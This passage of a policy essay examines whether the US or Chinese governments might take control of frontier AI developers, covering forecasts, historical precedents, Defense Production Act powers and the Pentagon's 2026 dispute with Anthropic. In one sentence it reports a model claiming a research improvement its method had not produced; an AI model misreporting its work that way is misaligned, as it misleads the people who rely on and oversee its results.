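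The rival would also face risks, though, because to get useful help it would have to send its code and research plans to a competitor. Anthropic, for example, normally stores Fable requests for 30 days. Serious research would also use huge numbers of tokens over long periods, which is harder to hide than a few hundred questions per account. OpenAI and Google would probably rather use their own models, so the customers most likely to take the risk are developers too far behind to have a good alternative.

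The safest course for the leader is to sell a weaker model. Suppose its best model makes research ten times faster, while the one it sells makes research three times faster. After three months, the rival would be 24 months of ordinary progress behind, compared with 30 if the leader had sold nothing. The leader would keep most of its growing advantage and still earn revenue from the weaker model. So even a developer in the middle of an intelligence explosion could have good reason to keep its customers, provided it had enough chips to serve them.

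### Why a company is the least likely to dominate

A company that got far ahead of its rivals would still be subject to a government. Forethought compares a private company, a single government and a group of governments as possible first builders of AGI, and considers the company the least likely to end up dominating the world. The company's government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take control, or threaten to, once the company is clearly becoming too powerful. A government's own project has no such authority above it, although other countries could threaten war or withhold the equipment needed to make chips.

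This depends on the government noticing in time. In the most extreme row of the table, the gap grows from three months to 30 months in one quarter, about as long as METR spent studying Anthropic. Officials who relied on published reports would also miss whatever the company had redacted. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

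A developer hoping to escape control would therefore need to keep its progress secret while buying enormous amounts of computing power, then gain real-world power before anyone with an army reacted. Forethought expects the government to intervene well before that, which would lead to a government-led project set up hastily and without other countries.

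## Why a government might take over, and why it might not

A government that can stop a company from becoming too powerful doesn't have to run the company. It could buy access to the model like any other customer, ban a few dangerous uses and tax the profits, which is roughly how governments treat most technologies. Anyone who predicts a government takeover has to explain why a government would want more than this from advanced AI.

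### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner gives the best-known explanation in "The Project", the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His argument has three main premises:

1. Superintelligence will decide which countries have military power.
2. Start-ups can't protect superintelligence from foreign spies.
3. No state will leave something that decisive to private firms.

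In support of the first premise, Aschenbrenner expects the entire US arsenal to be obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. He imagines enemies with superhuman hacking skills, new biological weapons, and drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could use them.

The second premise depends on how easily people can copy software. A spy who steals the weights has stolen the superintelligence itself, and in 2024 AI companies let employees near the weights without vetting, according to Aschenbrenner. He thinks only a government can screen staff thoroughly, guard the data centres against attack and call on intelligence agencies for help. In his view, security alone is almost enough to make a government project necessary.

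The third premise is partly about who would control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive who had it might be able to overthrow the government, and that officials who understood this would not accept private control of it, just as they would not accept a privately owned nuclear arsenal.

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to understand transformative AI late and then act very quickly, as it did with Covid. In early March 2020 most American officials were still playing down the virus, and within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of the country's annual output. The trigger for AI might be a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a leading developer. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. The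 companies could take part as contractors or partners. Aschenbrenner points out that even this would give companies a larger role than they have in nuclear weapons, where they make parts for bombs but may never possess a finished one.

The weakest step is from the second premise to a government project. Defence contractors already keep military secrets with the government's help, so bad security at AI companies is a reason for the government to help them too, not necessarily to take them over. State projects also leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb while the army was guarding the laboratory.

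### How the forecast stands in December 2026

The US government hasn't announced an AGI project, and the leading developers are still competing. But Aschenbrenner's deadline is one to two years away, and several of his other predictions have held up well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes The New Yorker's judgement that spending on AI infrastructure now rivals the US defence budget, that Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, and that AI outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. These successes make it more likely that officials will be alarmed, but they are weaker evidence about how officials would respond.

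So far, officials have mostly created committees and changed terminology. On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that included the vice president and the treasury secretary. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence would lead it, which fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that security officials would become involved. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) says its job is to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". None of these steps creates a project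 to train models or merge companies.

Some critics doubted that the technology would arrive soon enough to provoke a takeover. In August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that AGI by 2027 required several leaps of faith. Kannegieter wrote that models couldn't reason about situations missing from their training data, and that developers might run out of good data by about 2028. Kannegieter also argued that a model that invented even a small share of its facts would be useless as a researcher, because it would build new work on its own errors. Kannegieter worried that a false deadline could lead governments to justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories, when another decade would give them time to prepare.

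Some of Kannegieter's evidence is now out of date. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, the best model scored 43 per cent in July 2024, while people averaged 84. By ARC Prize's count, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 95.8 per cent on a harder version. The worry that AI models would be unreliable researchers has held up better. In Epoch AI's research test, Claude Fable 5 claimed an improvement that its method hadn't produced. But expert opinion has moved towards Aschenbrenner's dates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

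Faster progress doesn't necessarily make a government project more likely, because it gives officials a stronger motive to start one but less time to find the money, choose the companies and build secure sites. If superintelligence arrived next year, a private company would almost certainly have built it, and the government would have to decide what to do with a finished model.

### Control without a project

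A government could get much of the control it wanted without announcing a project or passing a law. Two officials might visit each leading developer, ask it to keep them informed about its progress, and hint that Congress could get involved if it refused. The developer would have good reason to agree, because existing laws on the export of military technology are broad, and its executives would not want to argue in court that they hadn't realised a machine able to invent weapons might have military uses. If AGI began to look close, the officials could ask for more, until they were deciding what the company could train and release.

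This route relies on the ordinary habits of security agencies, so it requires much less of a government than Aschenbrenner's crash programme. It also fits the events of 2026 better, since the government got Fable 5 taken off the market in June without owning any of Anthropic.

For a government to take over AGI, somebody in it has to take AGI seriously before a company builds it, and people who follow the subject closely disagree about whether anyone will. American officials also can't take over a developer in China. If several countries were close to AGI, the United States would need an agreement with the others to stop the technology from spreading, even if it controlled every company on its own territory.

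Quiet control would disrupt customers much less than a project would. The company would keep its staff, its investors and most of its sales, but it could no longer sell whatever worried the government.

### The left's case for public ownership

Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge because he fears China, while many on the left want public ownership because they fear the companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column published on 30 October, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few "oligarchs" shouldn't be allowed to keep. After some readers took this as a proposal for a bailout, Ackerman clarified in a 2 November follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing. The follow-up presents the issue as one of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a handful of companies has the last word, and proposes using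 the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence.

Ackerman's evidence that the companies can't be trusted is mixed. Ackerman cites an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, which is a serious reason not to leave the decision to Anthropic. Ackerman also cites a bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would block models that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50, but the threshold only determines which models are blocked in advance, and a company would still be subject to the laws that apply when its product hurts someone.

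Others on the left care more about who gets the money. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because developers built it from the collective work of humanity, and that any bailout should come with public ownership. Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) suggests that public models could follow democratic values instead of pursuing profit. Markets look less likely to reject the two companies since Anthropic's successful share sale in November. But Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers use AI to cheapen labour and would go on doing so if the state owned it.

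A state that took over a developer to keep its model away from enemies would restrict sales. If the state wanted to share the profits instead, it would need customers, so it would probably keep selling.

Some AI executives think a takeover is a real possibility. Sam Altman said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has spent months warning other executives that they will be nationalised if they threaten white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. In June, Fortune (2026) reported his view that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". But Karp sells software to the military, so he has an interest in persuading other companies to cooperate with it.

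### What states did with earlier technologies

The third premise, that no state leaves a decisive technology to private firms, can be checked against history. American governments have handled strategic industries in very different ways.

| Industry | What prompted the government to act | What the government did | What customers could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1942–54 | Fear that Germany would build a bomb first | Built and owned the plants, and hired companies and universities to run them | Radioactive isotopes for medicine and research, but no reactors |
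| Railways, 1917–20 | Traffic jams that delayed coal and war supplies | Ran the private railways, paid their owners rent, then gave them back | Transport as before, at higher prices |
| Long-distance radio, 1919 | A planned sale of the best transmitters to a British-owned company | Pressed the manufacturer to keep them in American hands, which led to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) | Messages and later radio sets, from an American company |
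| Semiconductors, from the 1950s | The need for small, reliable electronics in missiles | Paid for research, bought the products and restricted exports to rivals | Chips from many competing companies |

The Manhattan Project is the example that Aschenbrenner and many others have in mind. In 1942 the government couldn't buy an atomic bomb, because nobody made one. No company would have spent $2 billion on a weapon that might not work and that only one customer could lawfully use. The government therefore paid for everything but left much of the work to others. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

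The US government kept its nuclear monopoly after the war. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a new civilian commission owned practically all nuclear fuel and the plants that made it, and nobody could patent an atomic weapon. Congress let companies own reactors under licence in 1954, and let them own the fuel in 1964. Aschenbrenner cites civilian nuclear power as proof that private uses flourish once the danger has passed. They did eventually, but companies waited 12 years from the start of the Manhattan Project for permission to own a reactor, and most of today's AI companies would not survive a wait that long.

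The railways are the closest precedent for a takeover of working businesses. By late 1917, trains full of supplies were stuck outside the eastern ports. The government was already a customer and had marked so many shipments as urgent that the label meant little. Paying more wouldn't have helped, because each railway looked after its own traffic and competition law discouraged the companies from sharing tracks and wagons. President Wilson put the whole network under one manager in December, and the owners got it back 26 months later. Ordinary passengers and shippers could still buy transport, but war traffic went first and freight rates rose by about a quarter. A government that ran short of computing power in a war might treat data centres the same way, so that companies could still buy AI but would pay more and wait until military needs were met.

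With radio, the government mainly wanted to stop General Electric, which was about to sell its powerful transmitters to the Marconi company. The sale would have given Britain control of much of the world's long-distance communication. The US Navy had asked Congress for a permanent government monopoly on radio but didn't get it. Naval officers instead persuaded General Electric to form RCA, which bought Marconi's American business. Foreigners could own no more than a fifth of RCA's shares, and a naval officer attended its board meetings.

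Semiconductors are the clearest counterexample to the third premise. Chips guided nuclear missiles, so few things mattered more to military power, yet private companies designed, made and sold them. In 1962 the government bought practically every integrated circuit American companies made. By 1968 other customers bought most of them, and the average price had fallen from about $50 to less than $3. The military got cheaper and better chips because its suppliers also sold to makers of computers and hearing aids.

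### What made the government own instead of buy

The government took control when it couldn't buy what it needed, either because no seller existed or because the sellers couldn't work together. Otherwise, it bought what it needed and restricted foreign ownership or exports to keep the technology from rivals. Military importance doesn't explain the difference, because all four technologies had it.

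On this pattern, the AI of 2026 looks much more like semiconductors than like the atomic bomb. The government can choose among several sellers, each of which has private customers who help pay for the next model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. They could do so here, because the government's atomic bomb project had no private customers in 1942, while a takeover of Anthropic would affect a great many paying customers.

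The bomb is a better comparison than the missile chip if the model itself is too dangerous to sell. A missile chip is harmless without a missile, but someone who steals a superintelligence's weights may need only computers to use them. The third premise is therefore too strong, but a narrower version holds: a government is likely to take control of a technology if it thinks any private sale or ownership would endanger the state.

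*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 study from the think tank IAPS, examined 35 American innovations and counted the government as leading those where it both directed development and acquired the result. The government led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects, 57 per cent of the technologies with both helpful and harmful uses, 40 per cent of the technologies that spread throughout the economy and 23 per cent of past AI breakthroughs. Transformative AI would belong in all of these groups, so an estimate of how likely the government is to lead its development depends largely on which group is used. The government did not nationalise a company partway through development in any of the 35 cases.

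### Reasons to hold back

The history of chips supports the objection that a government can get what it wants as a customer. The government could pay for military versions of a model and ask for the first copies, while still leaving the developer to raise its own money. Aschenbrenner would reply that a customer can't stop the developer from selling to someone else or losing the weights to a spy. But a regulator can address both, as RCA's ownership rules did for radio. A government that bought what it needed and restricted the rest would have little reason to own the developer unless it distrusted the people running it or wanted to control the pace of development.

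Civilian use also brings growth and tax revenue. If AI made the roughly $30 trillion US economy 1 per cent larger, output would rise by $300 billion a year, of which the federal government would collect about $50 billion. A government that kept the technology for its army would give this up, and probably much of the private investment too. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, cites a description of AI spending as "a massive private sector stimulus program". But losing 1 per cent of output won't deter a government that expects to lose a war. It could also keep most of the growth by reserving only the newest model and letting companies sell older ones. The lost growth and revenue are therefore a better argument against a total ban on sales than against a takeover.

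Officials mostly don't know how to build frontier AI. Several participants in the IAPS workshop pointed out that government laboratories are far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent. The best researchers might resign if the government nationalised their company. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that the government would be competent either, and notes that in the early days of the atomic project, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of just $6,000. Still, the army didn't know how to make plutonium in 1942, so it hired people who did. A government that lacks expertise is more likely to use contractors than to stay out.

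Thierer's main objection is that government control is dangerous in itself. Officials would choose which firms and ideas deserved support, and companies would compete to please them instead of their customers. Thierer recalls that the agency regulating American airline routes and fares protected the existing airlines so thoroughly that Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran it, helped abolish it. A government with its own AI project would have even more reason to hold back competitors, and it might also use AI to control what people could learn. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, a free-speech campaigner, who warns that a government monopoly could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge".

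Thierer's R Street Institute article complains that the head of the US broadcasting regulator has threatened to revoke private broadcasters' licences over news coverage he disliked. The example supports a broader conclusion than Thierer draws. If a licence is enough to put pressure on private companies, keeping AI companies private won't protect their users from the government, and private sale under state permission carries much of the danger that Thierer sees in nationalisation.

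Aschenbrenner replies to this kind of objection by comparing the government with AI companies. The US military could already seize power if its members chose to, he says, but laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented it for more than two centuries. He says the special boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them. But this comparison overlooks his own claim that a chief executive could carry out a coup without employees' help, because AI would be doing their work by then. A president whose AI did the work of soldiers wouldn't need obedient generals either. Aschenbrenner wants checks on the project, such as Senate confirmation of its leaders, but it is unclear whether a Congress with no superintelligence of its own could enforce them.

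Thierer's objection is a reason to oppose a takeover, but it makes one less likely only if enough voters, judges and politicians agree with it. In the 2025 workshop, three participants thought the political climate ruled out nationalisation. A year later, a senator proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, and the Trump administration was discussing shareholdings with the companies.

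### How likely forecasters think a takeover is

The most careful estimate of the chance of a government project comes from the IAPS workshop. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated who would build the first AI able to speed up research on AI methods tenfold, which the study calls AIR-10. Assuming that "AIR-10 is first developed in the US by December 31st, 2035", they gave the probability that it would be "built and acquired via a USG-led project" (USG is the US government). The average answer was 34 per cent, with the experts averaging 40 and the forecasters 28.

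Most of the 34 per cent comes from arrangements that a company might accept willingly. The participants gave 14 per cent to a group of laboratories under government leadership and 9 per cent to a single private contractor. They gave 4 per cent to a government laboratory, 4 per cent to nationalisation partway through, and 3 per cent to legal compulsion. They were very unsure, with an average range of 11 to 61 per cent for the total. They hardly changed their minds after seeing the historical cases and hearing one another's reasons.

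Other forecasts ask different questions.

| Forecast | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 69 forecasters | December 2024 | A nationalised organisation develops the first AGI | 12% |
| IAPS workshop, 11 participants | 2025 | A US government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10 | 34% |
| Metaculus, 82 forecasters | November 2025 | The US government takes control of a US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% |
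| Kalshi | March 2026 | The US government takes operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030 | 37% |
| Kalshi | June 2026 | The same | 40% |

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' predictions. Its older question asks whether the group that builds the first AGI will belong to a nationalised organisation, and its newer one, from 2025, asks whether Washington will take over an American AI company or project by the end of 2028. On Kalshi, where people bet real money, a contract pays out if the government has "taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 1 January 2030. PredictMarketCap, which tracks such markets, recorded the contract's price in March, and Octagon AI recorded it in June.

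Kalshi's extra year explains little of the gap between the two forecasts. Metaculus's 20 per cent chance by the end of 2028 is about 7 per cent a year, which would give only 24 per cent by Kalshi's deadline. The rest of the gap could reflect the political events of early 2026, or the fact that different people made the predictions. Both questions are also so broad that the answer would be yes if the government took over one failing start-up to protect a military contract, even if this affected hardly any customers.

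The IAPS question is narrower, but it doesn't measure the risk to customers either. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a powerful system after a company had built it. Such a takeover could end private sales immediately, but it wouldn't count towards the 34 per cent, because the government must also have decided when training started and stopped. A system that a contractor built for the government would count, even if the contractor kept a copy and sold access to it.

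## What legal powers a government has, and whether a takeover would work

A government that wanted to take over a frontier developer would need the legal power to do it, and would need the company to keep producing good models afterwards. In the United States, the president has clear authority to make companies fill military orders first. The president's authority to make a company change its product is much weaker, and the authority to seize the company is doubtful unless Congress passes a new law.

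### From contracts to seizure

Cheng and Katzke expect soft nationalisation to proceed one measure at a time, each prompted by a new security concern, with full ownership only as a last resort. American officials tend to believe that private competition keeps the country ahead, and a company like Google would be extremely hard to buy or separate from its AI work.

Most of the lesser measures have precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power stations, and in 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives. The table lists the measures roughly in order of severity.

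| Measure | Who owns the company | Who controls the model | What happens to other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | Its shareholders | The developer, within terms it has accepted | They keep their access |
| Duty to report or admit inspectors | Its shareholders | The developer, with officials watching | They keep their access |
| Permission to train, release or sell | Its shareholders | The developer, subject to a government veto | Only approved customers can buy |
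| Government appointees on the board | Its shareholders | Partly the appointees | It depends on what the appointees want |
| Compulsory orders | Its shareholders | The government, for the work it orders | They wait, or pay more |
| Seizure | The government, or shareholders who have lost control | The government | They get what the government chooses to release |

A customer could lose access at the third step, long before the government owned anything. The export-control order of June 2026 cut off users of Fable 5 in this way.

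The forecast that government control will grow step by step is easy to confirm, because almost any new rule counts as a step. Cheng and Katzke's prediction that the government will stop short of ownership could more easily prove wrong. Events since 2024 fit that prediction, but no developer has yet built a model that would make officials feel they had to decide whether to take ownership.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

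The strongest compulsory powers come from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed during the Korean War. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) separates the powers that governments use routinely from those that courts have hardly examined. As of February 2026, the act ran through September of that year, so any later use depends on Congress having renewed it.

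The power that governments use routinely is the priority order, which requires a company to serve the government before anyone else. The Pentagon regularly buys software this way. Under such an order, an AI developer would have to serve the government first, but with the same model that everyone else uses.

Even a priority order could hurt other customers if chips were scarce. In the earlier example of a developer with 100 units of computing power, customers got 70 units, research got 30, and the last unit was worth $5 in either use. If the government placed a priority order for 40 units, the developer would have 60 left. Customers would then get 50 and research 10, and the last unit would be worth $7 in either use.

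Under the act, the president can also make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but has barely used the allocation power since. Rozenshtein considers two demands the government might make of an AI developer under these broader powers.

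One possible order is for the existing model without the developer's usage restrictions. The government could argue that the weights are the same, so it is buying the same product on different terms. The developer could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. The act's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

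The other demand is to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain requests. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the DPA doesn't clearly say that the president can order one. Courts have recently been sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague laws. They might also treat choices about training as a form of speech, in which case the government would be forcing a company to express values it rejects. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order Apple to help. The government would have a better case under the DPA, which gives it specific power over production, than the FBI had under a general law about court orders.

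Developers may give in even if no court has ruled on these questions. Refusing a valid order is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Rozenshtein points out that a threat only has to be credible enough to change what the company does.

### Seizing a company

A president who wanted to go further would face a precedent from the Korean War. In April 1952, Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress hadn't authorised the seizure, and the majority didn't accept that a president could order it without Congress, even in wartime.

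The DPA contained a power to requisition property at the time, but Truman's lawyers considered it too slow, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. The military draft law still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. It is unclear whether a court would regard a model as "articles or materials", or a research company as a plant.

*Youngstown* gives companies less protection when a president only decides what the government will buy. Anthropic relied on the case in 2026 to challenge an order that all federal agencies stop using its products, and lost on that point. Congress could also pass a law authorising a takeover, as it did in 1916, which allowed Wilson to take over the railways in 1917.

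The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In 1951 the Supreme Court applied this to a coal mine the government had run temporarily during the Second World War. In 1984 it held that trade secrets can be property too, and the same rule would presumably cover secret model weights. Paying for Anthropic at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its November share sale would cost more than a quarter of what the federal government collects in a year.

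Taking a copy of the weights might be far cheaper. Compensation normally depends on what the owner loses rather than what the government gains, and a developer that kept its own copy and all its customers might lose little. The duty to pay would not necessarily delay a seizure, because owners can usually sue for the money only afterwards. The duty also protects shareholders better than it protects customers, who would receive nothing for losing access to a model they had only rented.

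### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, then blacklisted the company instead. They disagreed over the terms on which the military could use Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which became known as its red lines.

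In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

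The Pentagon held that the law and elected officials, not a supplier's terms of service, should limit what the military does. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. If so, an urgent operation might have to wait for a company's permission. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

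On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company to have received it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic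 PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

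Lin also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the company showed, and the government didn't dispute, that it couldn't access a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it, and that the government hadn't explained in its records why those tests would miss a poisoned update.

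The government weakened its own case. It had considered declaring Claude essential to national defence only days before declaring it a danger. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the needs of an ongoing war against what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk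 Label*). Judge Karen Henderson said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the constitutional claims that Anthropic had won in California.

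Katsas's worry about unpredictability would apply to any frontier model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors, so unpredictability doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The government's better argument is that a military shouldn't have to depend on a supplier it doesn't trust. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that distrust justified punishing Anthropic throughout the economy.

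The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling makes all contractors less certain about what might count as a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October.

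For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Under Lin's ruling, it cannot forbid those contractors to use Claude for anything else, and other agencies cannot carry out Trump's order.

### A government that wanted use without ownership

Hegseth wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits. He never asked for shares in the company, a seat on its board or the model's weights, and neither of his threats would have changed who owned the company. This fits Cheng and Katzke's view that governments prefer lesser measures. But the designation is an odd step towards soft nationalisation, because a customer that leaves loses some of its influence over the company.

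The government kept some ties with Anthropic. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and news reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The government apparently valued the strongest model enough to deal with a company it was calling a security risk in court.

Hegseth could reject Anthropic because, as he told Amodei, the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". If Anthropic had been a year ahead of everyone else, blacklisting it would have deprived the military of something no other supplier could provide, and compelling it under the DPA would have looked more attractive. Competition between developers therefore protects each of them from compulsion, and a developer that pulled far ahead would lose that protection.

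### Whether a seized developer would stay in the lead

Officials could copy a developer's weights in a few hours, but its staff could resign. Drawing on several years of technical work at a frontier developer, jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that coercion would destroy much of what the government wanted. Researchers there have no reliable recipe for a better model, so they rely on judgement about which experiments to trust and on unwritten knowledge of how fragile systems behave. Many of the most valuable researchers are rich, care about the company's mission and could easily find another job, partly because California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

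The essay describes a scenario in which the Pentagon gradually tightens its control over Anthropic. The Pentagon first obtains an existing model on its own terms, but competitors overtake that model within months. It then forces the company to remove the refusals from a newer model. Employees work shorter hours and write more memos to protect themselves, and a few senior safety researchers leave. Investors worry about political risk, so the company struggles to pay for its chips. The government rescues the company in return for board seats, but the company it now controls is no longer at the frontier.

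How much staff departures matter after a takeover depends on how far they slow research. If a seized developer is three months ahead of a rival that continues at the ordinary pace, its lead disappears in six months if departures halve its pace, but lasts 30 months if they reduce it by only a tenth.

The events of 2026 support part of the argument. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, although their companies might have gained from its exclusion, so researchers seem to care how a government treats a developer. But investors still bought Anthropic's shares eight months after the designation. Lin's injunction had suspended most of the penalties for much of that time, and nobody had forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, so a real seizure could still have the effects that jhallard describes.

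The essay also gives the best argument against its own conclusion. Developers are trying to automate research, and the less they need particular people, the less damage resignations can do. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but if it came to depend on 15 executives supervising AI researchers, it would be much more like a defence contractor, which the government knows how to manage. The government might therefore get a working developer by waiting, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience".

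That moment doesn't seem to have arrived, since developers still need people to choose the research questions and check the answers. But the weights of an AI able to do nearly all research would include much of the skill that now leaves with the staff, so the possibility of staff leaving would give a developer the least protection from a takeover just when Aschenbrenner expects governments to become most alarmed.

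Resignations would also matter less to a government that only wanted to keep a dangerous model away from everyone else, because it could lock up the weights and let the staff leave. It would need the researchers only if it also wanted to build the next model, and it might keep enough of them by offering good pay, plenty of chips and, like the Manhattan Project, a cause they believed in.

### What China can require, and what it has done

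The Chinese government has broader powers over its AI companies. A company there would have little hope of winning a lawsuit like Anthropic's, because the Communist Party controls the courts. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to assist intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources in an emergency, with compensation. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any generative AI that could influence opinion.

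The 2023 rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, so a Chinese developer would need this permission to sell a chatbot to the public, but not to keep a stronger model in-house.

Beijing has used its powers mostly to steer companies. Regulators have approved hundreds of AI services, and in 2025 they discouraged large technology firms from buying some of Nvidia's chips. The Wall Street Journal reported the same year that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because the officials feared these people would reveal secrets. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Restrictions on travel and foreign takeovers address the problem that jhallard describes by making it harder for people to leave with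 their unwritten knowledge.

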